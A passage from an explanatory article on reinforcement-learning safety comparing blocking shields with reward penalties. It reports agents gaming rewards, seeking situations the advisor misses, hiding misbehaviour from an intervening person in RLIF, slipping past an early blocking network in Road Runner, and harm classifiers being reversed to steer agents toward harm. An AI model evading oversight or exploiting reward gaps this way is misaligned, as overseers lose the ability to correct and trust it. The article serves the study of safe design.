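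Saunders and colleagues measured what a penalised agent would do without its block by counting how often it still attempted a catastrophe after mastering Pong. It made 0.012 attempts per episode, about one every 83 episodes. They traced these attempts to forgetting. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains no penalties, and further updates gradually overwrite what it learned from them. The probability it gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most likely action. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent received penalties.

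### What an agent learns from each kind of advice

If the advice affects only the choice of action, designers can compare the action the agent would have taken with the one it took. Saunders and colleagues could count attempted catastrophes because the blocking mechanism was separate from the agent. When the advice is part of the reward, the learned value of stealing is a single number, and designers can't tell from a value of −10 that the environment still gives a reward of 10 for the theft.

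Separate advice is also easy to replace or reverse. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agents that had learned with a harm penalty and used the classifiers to steer them towards harm. At w = 0.8, deception rose from 98 to 162 and killing rose from 102 to 163, about the same as in agents trained only for points. They present the method as a way to correct an agent that has learned the wrong values, but anyone who can change the classifiers can also use it to make a well-behaved agent harmful.

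Adding advice to the reward gives the agent an incentive to seek out situations where the advice is wrong. Suppose stealing earns a reward of 10 in either of two shops, but the advisor recognises theft only in the first. If a penalty of 20 is added to the reward, stealing is worth −10 in the first shop and 10 in the second, so the agent goes to the second. If the penalty instead affects only which action the agent chooses, a Q-learning agent values both thefts at 10 and has no reason to prefer the second shop, though it will steal if it goes there. Adding bonuses for good behaviour creates a different problem, because an agent that earns extra reward for returning stolen goods can gain reward by stealing them first.

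Penalising the agent for being stopped creates a similar incentive. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method for training robots that gives a negative reward whenever a person begins to intervene. The person's corrections don't have to be close to the best actions, because the agent learns from the fact that someone stepped in. But the agent can also avoid the penalty by misbehaving in ways the person doesn't notice. Blocking doesn't remove the danger if the environment keeps rewarding the forbidden result. In Road Runner, one agent eventually found a way to die for extra points that an early version of the blocking network didn't recognise.
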